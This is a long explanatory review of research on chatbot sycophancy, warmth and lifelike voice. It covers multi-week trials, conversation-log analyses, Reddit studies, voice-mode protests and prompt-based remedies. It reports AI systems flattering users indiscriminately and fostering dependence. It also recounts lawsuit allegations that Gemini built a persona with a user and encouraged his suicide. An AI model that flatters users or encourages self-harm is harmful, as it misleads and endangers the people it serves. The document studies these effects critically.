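Sometimes a chatbot is right to agree with the user. A person who has left a violent partner may ask whether they were cruel to go, and "you did the right thing" would be kind and correct. A measure that counts every endorsement as sycophancy would penalise that reply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing people who ask for everyday advice isn't always harmful. A chatbot can also help someone by talking them out of an apology they don't owe. Batista and Griffiths add that in creative work, users often want the chatbot to go along with their ideas.

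Meng's letter also warns that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic. The low marks for the objective assistant suggest this can happen, although a chatbot can acknowledge someone's feelings without endorsing what they did.

Testing these cases would take an experiment that the *Science* study didn't include, in which some participants are in the right. Researchers could use disputes that outsiders had clearly decided, half for the user and half against, and compare a chatbot that always agrees with one that gives the outsiders' verdict. The agreeing chatbot should make people less willing to apologise whether or not they were at fault. The other chatbot should make people more willing to apologise only when they were at fault.

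## Trials that followed users for weeks

The effect of one conversation with a chatbot that always agrees might fade by the next day. Repeated conversations could strengthen it, or could teach the user to see through the flattery. To find out, several teams have paid people to keep talking to an assigned chatbot for three or four weeks. Most of these trials used typed chat, but one, by MIT and OpenAI, compared text with two kinds of voice. It is the best available test of how a chatbot's voice affects users over time, though its evidence is weaker than its size suggests.

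### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, one of which lasted three weeks. Three of the researchers also ran the *Nature* experiment on warm models. In the three-week trial, 1,364 Americans got an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 typed conversations with it about personal matters. They chose from 16 topics, each involving something possibly unwise that they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot's approval could therefore harm them, as it could harm the driver with the food-truck loan.

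All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. They differed only in how they treated the user's views. The agreeing chatbot supported them, the challenging one looked for flaws, and the neutral one offered several perspectives. The model then revised each of the neutral chatbot's replies to remove any remaining validation. This revision may have removed some warmth too, since a phrase like "anyone would be hurt by that" is both kind and validating. Even so, the trial separates agreement from tone better than Naveed and Fain's experiment, in which the instructions changed both.

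The table compares the agreeing chatbot with the neutral one. Effect sizes are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of agreement | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | −0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
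| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |

Both significant effects are small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the neutral chatbot's user would be more satisfied with their social life about 56% of the time. By the end, people with the agreeing chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask those close to them. This shift appeared early and then held steady, but the feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew over time, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

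Ibrahim and colleagues think the agreeing chatbot made people less satisfied by raising the standard they held others to. Its users felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with an average gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. A statistical analysis supports this explanation, but the researchers couldn't assign people to feel understood, so something else may explain the link between feeling understood by the chatbot and being less satisfied. They had also registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure.

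The "effortful" part of the title comes from a different study, in which 592 people had just one conversation each. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through. They were predicting a conversation they hadn't had, and the study doesn't show that the effect builds up over time.

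Some effects of single sessions did not reappear in the three-week trial. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot had raised people's opinion of themselves. After three weeks of personal advice, users of the agreeing chatbot rated themselves no higher relative to the average person than users of the neutral one, and were no more certain of their views. They were more certain than users of the challenging chatbot. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeing chatbot didn't make them blame the other party in a conflict any more than one with the neutral chatbot did.

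These null results suggest that part of the large effect in the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, which had no neutral chatbot, came from criticism making people more contrite. They don't show that agreement is harmless, since people with the agreeing chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, on topics where following it could be a mistake.

In another of the five studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots, unlabelled, for three turns each and then chose one to continue with. The agreeing chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The alternatives may have seemed unusually cold, because the neutral chatbot lacked even the mild validation people are used to.

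### Liking it less and missing it more

A preference formed in three turns may not last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked people's opinions of a chatbot over 20 conversations. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector made the model write as if it wanted to befriend the user. It joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed personal interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made the model formal and distant. Unlike written instructions, the vector kept working when a user asked the chatbot to behave differently.

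The team prepared five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from very distant to very friendly. In the main trial, 1,996 British adults chatted by text with one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered further questions a month later.

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the distant ones more engaging. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

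Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour later on. This is a problem for any developer who relies on short tests. GPT-Live's lead over OpenAI's older voice in the company's short test might shrink after a month of use if enthusiasm for a lively voice fades as it did for these typed chatbots.

Users stayed attached to the chatbot even as their enthusiasm faded. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, and users of the friendly versions scored 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, mainly because of a jump in the last week, when people were about to lose access. But people also felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because their participants asked for advice,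 whereas half of Kirk's debated government policy.

The researchers worry most about people who come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependence. They found it in 23% of participants, but about 25% would have shown the same combination if liking and sadness had drifted up or down at random, which makes the figure less alarming. The comparison between versions is better evidence, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a distant one.

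Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked with the moderately friendly version, and the friendliest version put people off. Kadambi and colleagues likewise found that, in single sessions, going from medium to maximal warmth added nothing. A very friendly chatbot may therefore be worse at keeping users than a moderately friendly one. According to the trial team's tests of 100 models, the typical model released in 2025 was already approaching the level of friendliness that people became most attached to.

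After a month of repeated use, users of the friendly versions believed more strongly that AI systems are really conscious (by 5 points out of 100) and were more interested in AI companionship (by 6 points). People who had talked to a friendly version only once showed neither effect a month later. Any immediate effect on them may have worn off by then, so it is unclear whether these effects build up slowly or appear at once and fade without further use.

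The friendly versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. They had no detectable effect on mental health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with an uncertainty of only 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a benefit of any practical size is unlikely.

The vector also changed how much the model agreed with people. In a separate test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the most distant setting to 89% at the friendliest. Participants used less extreme settings than these, but the trial still can't show whether they grew attached to the friendliness or to the agreement that came with it.

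### A month with one of three chatbots

The MIT and OpenAI trial is the main source of evidence on voice. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three types of conversation. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. This made nine groups of roughly 110 people each.

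Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 finished the trial and met its rules, which excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row or didn't keep to their assigned mode. Losing three-fifths of the sample weakens the randomisation, because people who stayed with an engaging voice for a month may differ from those who stayed with a flat one.

The engaging and neutral voices both came from Advanced Voice Mode and differed only in their written instructions. In each group, half of the participants heard a male-sounding voice called Ember and half heard a female-sounding one called Sol. The engaging version had to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", express its feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. The neutral version had to be "formal, composed, and efficient", keep its emotions in check and stay distant. The instructions therefore changed what the chatbot said as well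 as how it sounded.

Text users had ChatGPT's ordinary personality, so comparing text with either voice also means comparing different personalities. The researchers used a model to classify the chatbot's messages, and it labelled 47% of those in text as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The text chatbot's wording was therefore empathetic slightly more often than the engaging voice's, though the voice may have sounded warmer. Text users also revealed more about themselves, perhaps because people can type privately when they can't speak aloud.

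The trial had four main outcomes, all from questionnaires.

- Loneliness ran from 1 to 4, with statements such as "I lack companionship".
- Contact with people ran from 0 to 5. Participants counted the relatives and friends they had recently seen or heard from, could confide in and could call on for help.
- Emotional dependence ran from 1 to 5. It covered distress at losing the chatbot and a feeling of needing it to be available.
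- Problematic use, also from 1 to 5, covered compulsive use that disrupts life, such as losing sleep or hiding the habit from family.

### Small benefits, if the time is equal

Fang and colleagues estimated the difference between each voice's users and text users in the fourth week, adjusting for users' earlier scores, age, gender, type of conversation and time spent with the chatbot. The last column gives the change associated with one standard deviation more daily use.

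| Outcome | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.040 | −0.034 | +0.034 |
| Contact with people | +0.012 | +0.030 | −0.054 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.074 | −0.114 | +0.106 |
| Problematic use | −0.029 | −0.041 | +0.040 |

After controlling for time spent using the chatbot, both voices were associated with less loneliness, less dependence and less problematic use than text. The paper reports that all six of these differences were significant, but that neither voice differed significantly from text in users' contact with people. The six differences were very small, the largest being 0.114 points on a five-point scale. Most people weren't dependent to begin with, and the average dependence score after a week was 1.45.

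The results look worse for people who used the neutral voice a lot. Compared with text, each additional standard deviation of daily use went with 0.055 points less contact with people and 0.028 points more problematic use. At average use, neutral-voice users did slightly better than text users on both measures. They showed more problematic use than text users only above about one standard deviation over the average, or roughly eight minutes a day. The engaging voice showed no such pattern.

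These figures are less certain than the paper implies. The main table lists 981 observations, but its degrees of freedom (4,896) match an analysis that counted every participant five times, once for each survey. If the analysis did this, the true margins of error are about 2.2 times as wide as reported. The engaging voice's link with lower dependence would still be significant, and its link with less problematic use would be borderline. Neither voice's link with loneliness would be significant, nor would the findings about heavy users of the neutral voice. Another analysis in the paper, which also includes participants' personalities and opinions of the chatbot, has margins of error close to these wider ones and finds no significant effect of voice on loneliness. A third, which uses all the weekly surveys, finds no significant effect of voice on any of the four outcomes.

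Another limitation is that the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week with the chatbot, since people can't depend on something they haven't used. The comparison therefore leaves out any effect in that first week, when a lifelike voice was newest. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice before the study.

### Why equal time is a misleading comparison

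Participants had to talk for at least five minutes a day and could continue for as long as they liked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. The researchers estimated the text users' minutes from their messages, so these figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the voices probably kept people talking for longer.

Adjusting for time then causes two problems. The first is that it removes part of the voice's effect. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and longer use makes them more dependent, that extra dependence comes from the voice, but the adjusted figure leaves it out.

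We can roughly reverse the adjustment. Judging by the paper's confidence intervals, a standard deviation of daily use was about 2.7 minutes, so the engaging voice's extra 1.81 minutes amount to 0.67 of one. Its overall effect on dependence would then be

−0.114 + 0.67 × 0.106 ≈ −0.04,

about a third of the adjusted figure. The same calculation puts its overall effects on loneliness, contact with people and problematic use at around 0.01 points each. Simply giving people an engaging voice in place of text apparently made almost no difference to any of the four outcomes.

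The second problem is that people in different groups who spend the same amount of time with the chatbot may not be alike. Six minutes a day was average for someone with the engaging voice, but a text user who reached six minutes was unusually keen. If keen users also tend to become dependent, an equal-time comparison compares keen text users with ordinary voice users, which makes the voice look protective even if it has no effect. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but adjusting for how long people then chose to use the chatbot can undo that.

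The results for heavy users have the same weakness. Longer use was associated with more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with people, but nobody assigned participants to long or short use. In OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), people who had little contact with others at the start used the chatbot for slightly longer, and longer use was associated with a fall in contact. Even so, people who started with little contact tended to have more by the end, perhaps only because extreme scores usually drift back towards the average.

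Phang and colleagues also found that the heaviest tenth of users were most often in the condition with the engaging voice and no set topic. This fits the idea that a lively voice encourages a few people to talk a lot. An effect on such a small group would barely change the averages.

In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues reported that users given a voice of the opposite gender were lonelier (by 0.17 points) and more dependent (by 0.16). Both differences are larger than any effect in the table. The researchers had assigned the voices at random, which makes this comparison more credible than most exploratory ones. But in an appendix, they say they coded a matching voice as 1 and a different one as 0, which would reverse the finding, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

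### Personal conversations and future choices

With time spent chatting held equal, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who talked about anything they liked.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to ask whom people would rather talk to about personal matters in future. Over the month, preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only among people whose conversations had been personal. This agrees with the team's two single-session experiments. In those, people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to either a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the chatbot would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. People who had originally asked for a human also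 shifted towards AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people became more likely to say they would turn to an agreeing chatbot for advice. Of the single-session findings, this one has held up best over several weeks. The change matters most if the chatbot's advice is poor.

### No test of judgement

The MIT and OpenAI trial asked participants at the end how much they trusted the chatbot, but it didn't test whether a voice made people believe false answers or make bad decisions. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. Either could have caused the other, and neither rating measures whether the trust was deserved. To measure overreliance, the researchers could have had the chatbot give a few wrong answers in the first and fourth weeks and counted how many people accepted them.

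GPT-Live has largely replaced Advanced Voice Mode, the voice used in the trial. The classifier marked 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, against 3% in text. Fang and colleagues suggest this may be because the system interrupted people. People may find GPT-Live more pleasant and so talk for longer, or they may trust it more, with better reason. There seems to be no published trial of similar length on a full-duplex voice, so nobody yet knows whether the near-zero averages would hold for one.

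### Taking the chatbot away

Everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what a month without one would have done. Loneliness and contact with people both fell slightly in all groups, but the time of year could explain both changes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or, as a comparison group, played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but a trial of that size would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

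Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the usual design by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They enforced this with software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still less lonely than the one-day group, although about 30% of participants didn't answer the follow-up survey. The two-week group's general mood and wellbeing did not detectably improve.

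Compared with the usage figures, this is better evidence that chatbots can make people lonelier, because the researchers decided who stopped using them. But participants knew which group they were in, and may have made a special effort to see friends.

Lifelike voices and flattery may have little to do with this effect. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked it. A curt, accurate assistant could also replace those exchanges. Zhao and colleagues also found that heavy daily users gained no more from stopping than light users, which doesn't fit well with the idea that every extra minute of use does more harm.

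## Evidence from real use: conversation records, surveys and individual cases

The trials lasted a month at most, and participants used the chatbot that researchers gave them. In ordinary life, people decide for themselves whether to speak or type, what to discuss and when to stop. Companies' conversation records, surveys and individual cases show some of the effects of this everyday use, including harms that a trial would probably miss. But researchers did not randomly assign these users a voice or an agreeable chatbot, so it is hard to separate the chatbot's effects from differences that already existed among the users.

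### Counting emotion in three million conversations

Alongside their trial, Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations from late 2024. A language model answered set questions about each one, such as whether the assistant had used a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie", producing roughly 36 million answers in all. The researchers saw only the results, and no one read the conversations themselves.

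The team calls these questions classifiers. Five broad ones checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, compulsive use or dependence. Twenty narrower ones checked for particular behaviour, such as a user asking for support or the assistant mirroring the user. To save computing, the model skipped a narrow question when the answers to the related broad ones were negative, so it would not count a pet name in an otherwise businesslike chat.

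The team acknowledges that the resulting picture is rough. The classifiers worked from transcripts, so they missed tone of voice, and they checked for emotion rather than wrong answers. Even a perfect record of conversations would leave out what users did next. It could show ChatGPT telling the driver with the food-truck loan that the signed note secures the money, but not whether the driver went on to lend it.

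### Do voices make people emotional, or do emotional people choose voices?

In a preliminary run on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. Phang and colleagues had expected real-time speech to encourage emotional use, and this result looks like strong support for that.

Two other results point the other way. Standard Voice, which read a text model's replies aloud, set off the classifiers slightly more often than the more lifelike Advanced Voice Mode did. Phang and colleagues suggest this was because people weren't yet used to Advanced Voice Mode, which was new. In their trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users' conversations were not clearly more emotional than text users'. The team concludes that people who want emotional contact tend to choose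 voice.

That kind of choice can produce a large gap by itself. Imagine 1,000 conversations, 100 of them from people looking for emotional support. Those people get emotional in 30% of their conversations and everyone else in 1%, whether they speak or type. But the people looking for support hold 50% of their conversations by voice, and the others only 5%.

| | By voice | By text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with people seeking support | 50 | 50 |
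| Conversations with everyone else | 45 | 855 |
| Emotional conversations expected | 15.5 | 23.6 |
| Share that are emotional | 16% | 2.6% |

In this example, voice conversations are six times as likely to be emotional, even though the voice has no effect on anyone. The same thing can happen with a single user. Someone who types at the office and talks to ChatGPT in bed at night will have more intimate conversations by voice, because of the hour and the privacy.

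These results don't rule out an effect of voice. Participants in the trial had to use an assigned voice, often on an assigned topic, and Phang and colleagues think this made emotional use less likely. Voice might also matter mainly to people who were already looking for company, and they would be a small minority in any trial.

### A few people account for most of it

For the main analysis, the team followed the heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode. Anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by message count on even one day joined this group and stayed in it. The comparison group was a random sample of other Advanced Voice Mode users. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often, in some cases more than twice as often. Because both groups used voice, this comparison cannot show whether voice and text differ in their effects.

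Emotional conversations were unusual even among the heavy users, about 6,000 of them, who spoke mostly English. Most of the classifiers flagged the typical heavy user's conversations rarely or never, often less than 1% of them. The tenth of users with the highest rates had conversations flagged regularly, and a small number of people had more than half of theirs flagged. The team ranked users separately for each classifier, so the people who talked most about loneliness were not necessarily those whom ChatGPT called by pet names such as "honey".

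Phang and colleagues also tracked individuals for up to three months. Most people's conversations changed little or became less emotional, while a few people's became more so. Some of the decline may be an artefact, because people entered the group on one of their busiest days and would tend to return to normal afterwards. Where conversations grew more emotional, it is unclear from the records whether ChatGPT caused the change or something had gone wrong in the person's life, such as a divorce.

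### "This is our last day together"

OpenAI was already considering whether users might become attached to Advanced Voice Mode before releasing it. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes tests of the underlying model by staff and more than 100 outside testers. Some testers used language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed harmless but worth studying over longer periods. It also warned that a human-like voice could worsen people's misplaced trust in false answers.

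This evidence is anecdotal. OpenAI doesn't say how many such remarks it found, and people testing the product for a limited time may really have been on their last day with it. The warning about trust was a prediction based on other research, and the testing did not measure trust. But OpenAI had identified the central worry about lifelike voices nearly two years before it released GPT-Live.

### How Reddit users catch a flatterer

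Nobody outside the companies can read millions of private chats, but users also discuss their chatbots in public. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments written between July and December 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy because many people complain about flattery without knowing the technical term.

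Users had devised their own tests for sycophancy. Some noticed stock praise at the start of every reply. Others gave ChatGPT a business idea they knew to be bad, asked the same question with the opposite slant, tried a rival chatbot, or pretended to be somebody else. One person found that ChatGPT approved every suggestion for their startup, including deliberately weak ones. Researchers use similar tests. Most of the users' tests depend on comparing answers side by side, which is much easier on a screen than in a spoken conversation. The study did not cover voice conversations.

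Some people who noticed the flattery wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, or phrased questions to avoid revealing the answer they hoped for. Others learned to skip the compliments, moved to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The study doesn't test whether any of this improved the answers.

| What people discussed | Share of discussions |
|---|---|
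| Positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour | 10.0% |
| Serious concerns about it | 9.5% |
| Instructions to reduce it | 8.0% |
| Addiction | 1.4% |
| Loss of trust | 1.3% |

These figures show roughly equal numbers of supporters and critics, but they are much weaker evidence than an opinion poll. Software produced them by matching words against lists, a method that can misread sarcasm, and Noshin and colleagues call them estimates. The posts came from people who chose to write about the subject on one forum.

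The people whom flattery has fooled most completely are also likely to be missing from complaints about sycophancy. Someone who believes that their idea is brilliant has no reason to complain, and may instead post about how perceptive ChatGPT is. We learn that such people were fooled only if they find out themselves. One user was convinced that a project would succeed because ChatGPT praised it. When they learned that the praise was indiscriminate, they lost all motivation and gave the project up. Sycophancy may have harmed this person twice, first by misleading them and then by leaving them unable to tell whether the work had been any good.

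Users may also misremember how a chatbot behaved. One user recalled the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable, but in late April OpenAI released an update that it had to withdraw for being too flattering.

The positive posts often came from people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, some of whom said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues conclude that sycophancy may have therapeutic uses under professional supervision. But some of the validation these users described may have been accurate, in which case it wasn't sycophancy.

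Other users know that the praise is excessive and enjoy it anyway. In *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, the journalist Caddy (2026) describes finding AI's constant praise annoying and then meeting people who love it. The user quoted in her headline evidently recognised the flattery and still enjoyed it, so a warning label would have given this person no new information.

### A survey of people who use voice assistants

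Surveys can measure things that conversation records leave out, such as whether people regard a chatbot as a friend. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 survey responses from voice users in November 2024. Only a minority called ChatGPT a friend, although heavy users were slightly more likely to. Among roughly 400 people whose answers the team could match to their conversations, those who called it a friend had more emotional conversations. The survey may have missed people who used only the phone app, because it appeared on ChatGPT's website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

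*Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (KU News, October 2026) describes a University of Kansas survey in which Andrew Chen's team analysed answers from 277 users of voice assistants, which include Siri and Alexa. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and had less intention of giving it up. Human-likeness had no direct link with perceived risk and seemed to work mainly through enjoyment.

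Chen describes this as cause and effect, saying that people who hear a friendly voice tend to "forget about the security risk". The method, structural equation modelling, can't establish cause and effect by itself. Researchers draw a diagram of what they think affects what, and the method estimates the strength of each link and checks how well the diagram fits the answers. The researchers choose the direction of each link based on their theory.

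A simplified example shows the difficulty. Say that human-likeness and enjoyment have a correlation of 0.5, and enjoyment and perceived risk have one of −0.4. If human-likeness affects perceived risk only through enjoyment, the correlation between the two should be

0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2.

A survey that finds −0.2 fits both this account and its reverse, in which people who worry little about security relax and enjoy their assistant, and then come to hear it as more human because they enjoy it. It also fits a third account, in which enjoyment influences both worry about security and how human the assistant sounds. To choose between these accounts, researchers would have to change the voice themselves or at least follow people over time.

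The survey sampled only users, so it would miss people who had already got rid of their smart speaker over privacy worries. "Human-like" covers appearance and personality as well as voice. The survey measured how risky an assistant seems but did not compare this with how risky it is, and someone whose fears were exaggerated would be right to worry less.

The survey therefore suggests only that people who find a voice assistant human-like also tend to enjoy it and worry less about it. But when Cohn and colleagues assigned voices at random, listeners and readers thought a wrong answer would be equally risky. The two studies covered different risks, so they don't contradict each other, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that a voice makes people careless in general.

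### Protests over retired voices

In November 2026, OpenAI's decision to retire ChatGPT's two older voice modes upset some people who still used them. TechRadar's *I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me* reports complaints on Reddit and X from a small but very vocal group. A petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks OpenAI to keep Standard Voice alongside GPT-Live and preserve the original character of each of its voices.

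OpenAI had earlier planned to switch off Standard Voice on September 9, 2025, but dropped the plan a day later after a wave of complaints, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026). Nick Turley, then the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged that the voice was special to many people.

These users protested even though Standard Voice is the least lifelike of the three. Familiarity may therefore matter more to attachment than realism does. Phang and colleagues' survey similarly found that people were sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, with heavy users reporting slightly more distress.

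Attachment isn't the only explanation either. The petition gives practical, professional, educational and accessibility reasons. OpenAI has promised to make GPT-Live's answers deeper over time, which suggests some people may prefer the old mode for the depth of its answers. Someone who finds interruptions confusing may want a system that waits for them to finish speaking.

The protests also can't show how common such feelings are. The few voice users who still had an older voice four months after GPT-Live arrived were bound to include the people who liked the old voices best.

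### The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas

The most serious case involving a lifelike voice is a lawsuit over a suicide. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died in October 2025 after using Google's chatbot Gemini for about two months. His father sued Google in March 2026 for wrongful death and product liability (Fortune, 2026). The details below come from the family's complaint and from press accounts of the complaint and the chat transcripts. No court has found any of them to be true.

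Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing and shopping. He then tried Gemini Live, the spoken version, which could respond to emotion in a user's voice. That night he told it, "You're way too real," according to court documents quoted in The Guardian's *Google faces lawsuit after Gemini chatbot allegedly instructed man to kill himself*. His family alleges that Gemini's tone changed after he started using the voice feature, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

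Over the following weeks Gavalas named the chatbot Xia, and it called him its husband. It allegedly sent him on real-world missions to get it a robot body, and finally encouraged him to take his own life so that they could be together. CBS News reports that, according to the complaint, Gemini reassured him when he said he was afraid of dying. The family's lawyer says Gavalas had come to believe that Gemini was sentient. He had no documented history of mental health problems, according to The Decoder.

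Voice is clearly part of the family's account, but we can't isolate its effect in this case. According to The Decoder, the dangerous escalation began after Gavalas had both turned on Gemini Live and upgraded to a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. One, both or neither of these changes could have contributed.

The alleged behaviour also goes beyond sycophantic agreement with Gavalas's delusions. According to the complaint, Gemini supplied much of the story itself, including a persona he hadn't asked for and a claim that federal agents were watching him. If that is right, a test that counts how often a model agrees with false statements might have missed the danger.

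Google has said that Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. In court it has mostly made legal arguments. In May 2026 it asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that product liability claims don't suit a chatbot's changing replies, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The family replied in June that Gemini's outputs are not speech and that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect a dangerously designed product, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). In July Google answered that nobody can sue over a "hazard" that consists of words and ideas, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

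There seems to be no ruling yet. At this stage an American judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the law would then allow a claim. A ruling for either the family or Google therefore won't establish whether Gemini caused the death. Evidence about the voice, such as recordings or Google's own tests of the feature, would come out only if the case goes further.

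### Harms too rare for a trial

A case like this would probably never appear in an experiment. Suppose a lifelike voice led one user in 10,000 into a severe delusion within a month. A trial with 981 people, the number who completed the MIT and OpenAI study, would have a 91% chance of including no such person. Among 100 million users, 10,000 would be affected. If researchers looked for severe cases among the 981 and found none, they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 330. Participants in crisis would also be more likely than others to drop out.

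Real use also gives effects more time to appear. The Reddit user whose project collapsed believed in it and worked on it before discovering that the praise meant nothing. A four-week trial could easily end before that point.

But a list of cases doesn't show how common such episodes are among chatbot users. Lawsuits come from families who saved the chats and found a lawyer, and newspapers report the strangest cases. Some people would also have become ill without a chatbot. If one adult in 5,000 has a first delusional episode each year for unrelated reasons, 100 million users would include 20,000 such people, and many would have told the chatbot about it. To show that the chatbot adds to that number, researchers would need to know how often such episodes occur among similar people who don't use one. To show that the voice in particular is responsible, they would need to compare people who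 use it with similar people who only type.

On December 11, OpenAI will move its remaining Standard and Advanced users to GPT-Live, whether or not they want to switch, while some corporate customers will move later, according to InternetUA. This will allow a partial test of whether the new voice leads to more emotional conversations. Because these users did not choose the date, a sudden rise in such conversations that week could not be explained by lonely people deciding to try a new voice. The group is small and unusual, many of its members are annoyed, and the new system will change the answers as well as the sound. Still, this would be a better comparison than comparing people who chose to speak with people who chose to type, and OpenAI already has the classifiers to make it.

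## Attempts to reduce the effect and how well they work

OpenAI's classifiers can detect problems only in conversations that have already happened. To prevent these problems, a developer has to change what the chatbot says, how it sounds or what users know about it. Researchers have tested changes to what chatbots say far more thoroughly than changes to how they sound.

### A sentence in the system prompt

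The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to flatter. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave sycophantic answers to 42 of 437 adversarial questions from TruthfulQA (9.6%). An instruction to be truthful reduced that to about 9 (2.1%). The paper's more elaborate system reduced it to 6, which the paper counts as a further improvement of a third, though the difference is only three answers. On Gemini, the elaborate system reduced the rate from 46.0%, but it was still 14.2%.

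Short instructions also did well in *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of eight versions of Gemini. For seven of them, a plain ban on agreeing with false premises, flattering the user or validating unfounded beliefs worked better than elaborate reasoning instructions. The paper suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more room to rationalise agreement.

No single prompt reduces sycophancy in every model. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), one simple prompt lowered a Qwen model's sycophancy by 19 percentage points on one test and 11 on another, but raised a Llama model's by 14 points on the second test. Developers therefore have to test a prompt on the model they plan to release.

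Instructions also have a limited effect on harder material. *BrokenMath* (2025) measures how often models go along with false mathematical statements when asked to prove them. In one comparison, telling a model to check the problem before solving it reduced sycophancy from 55.5% to 43.7%.

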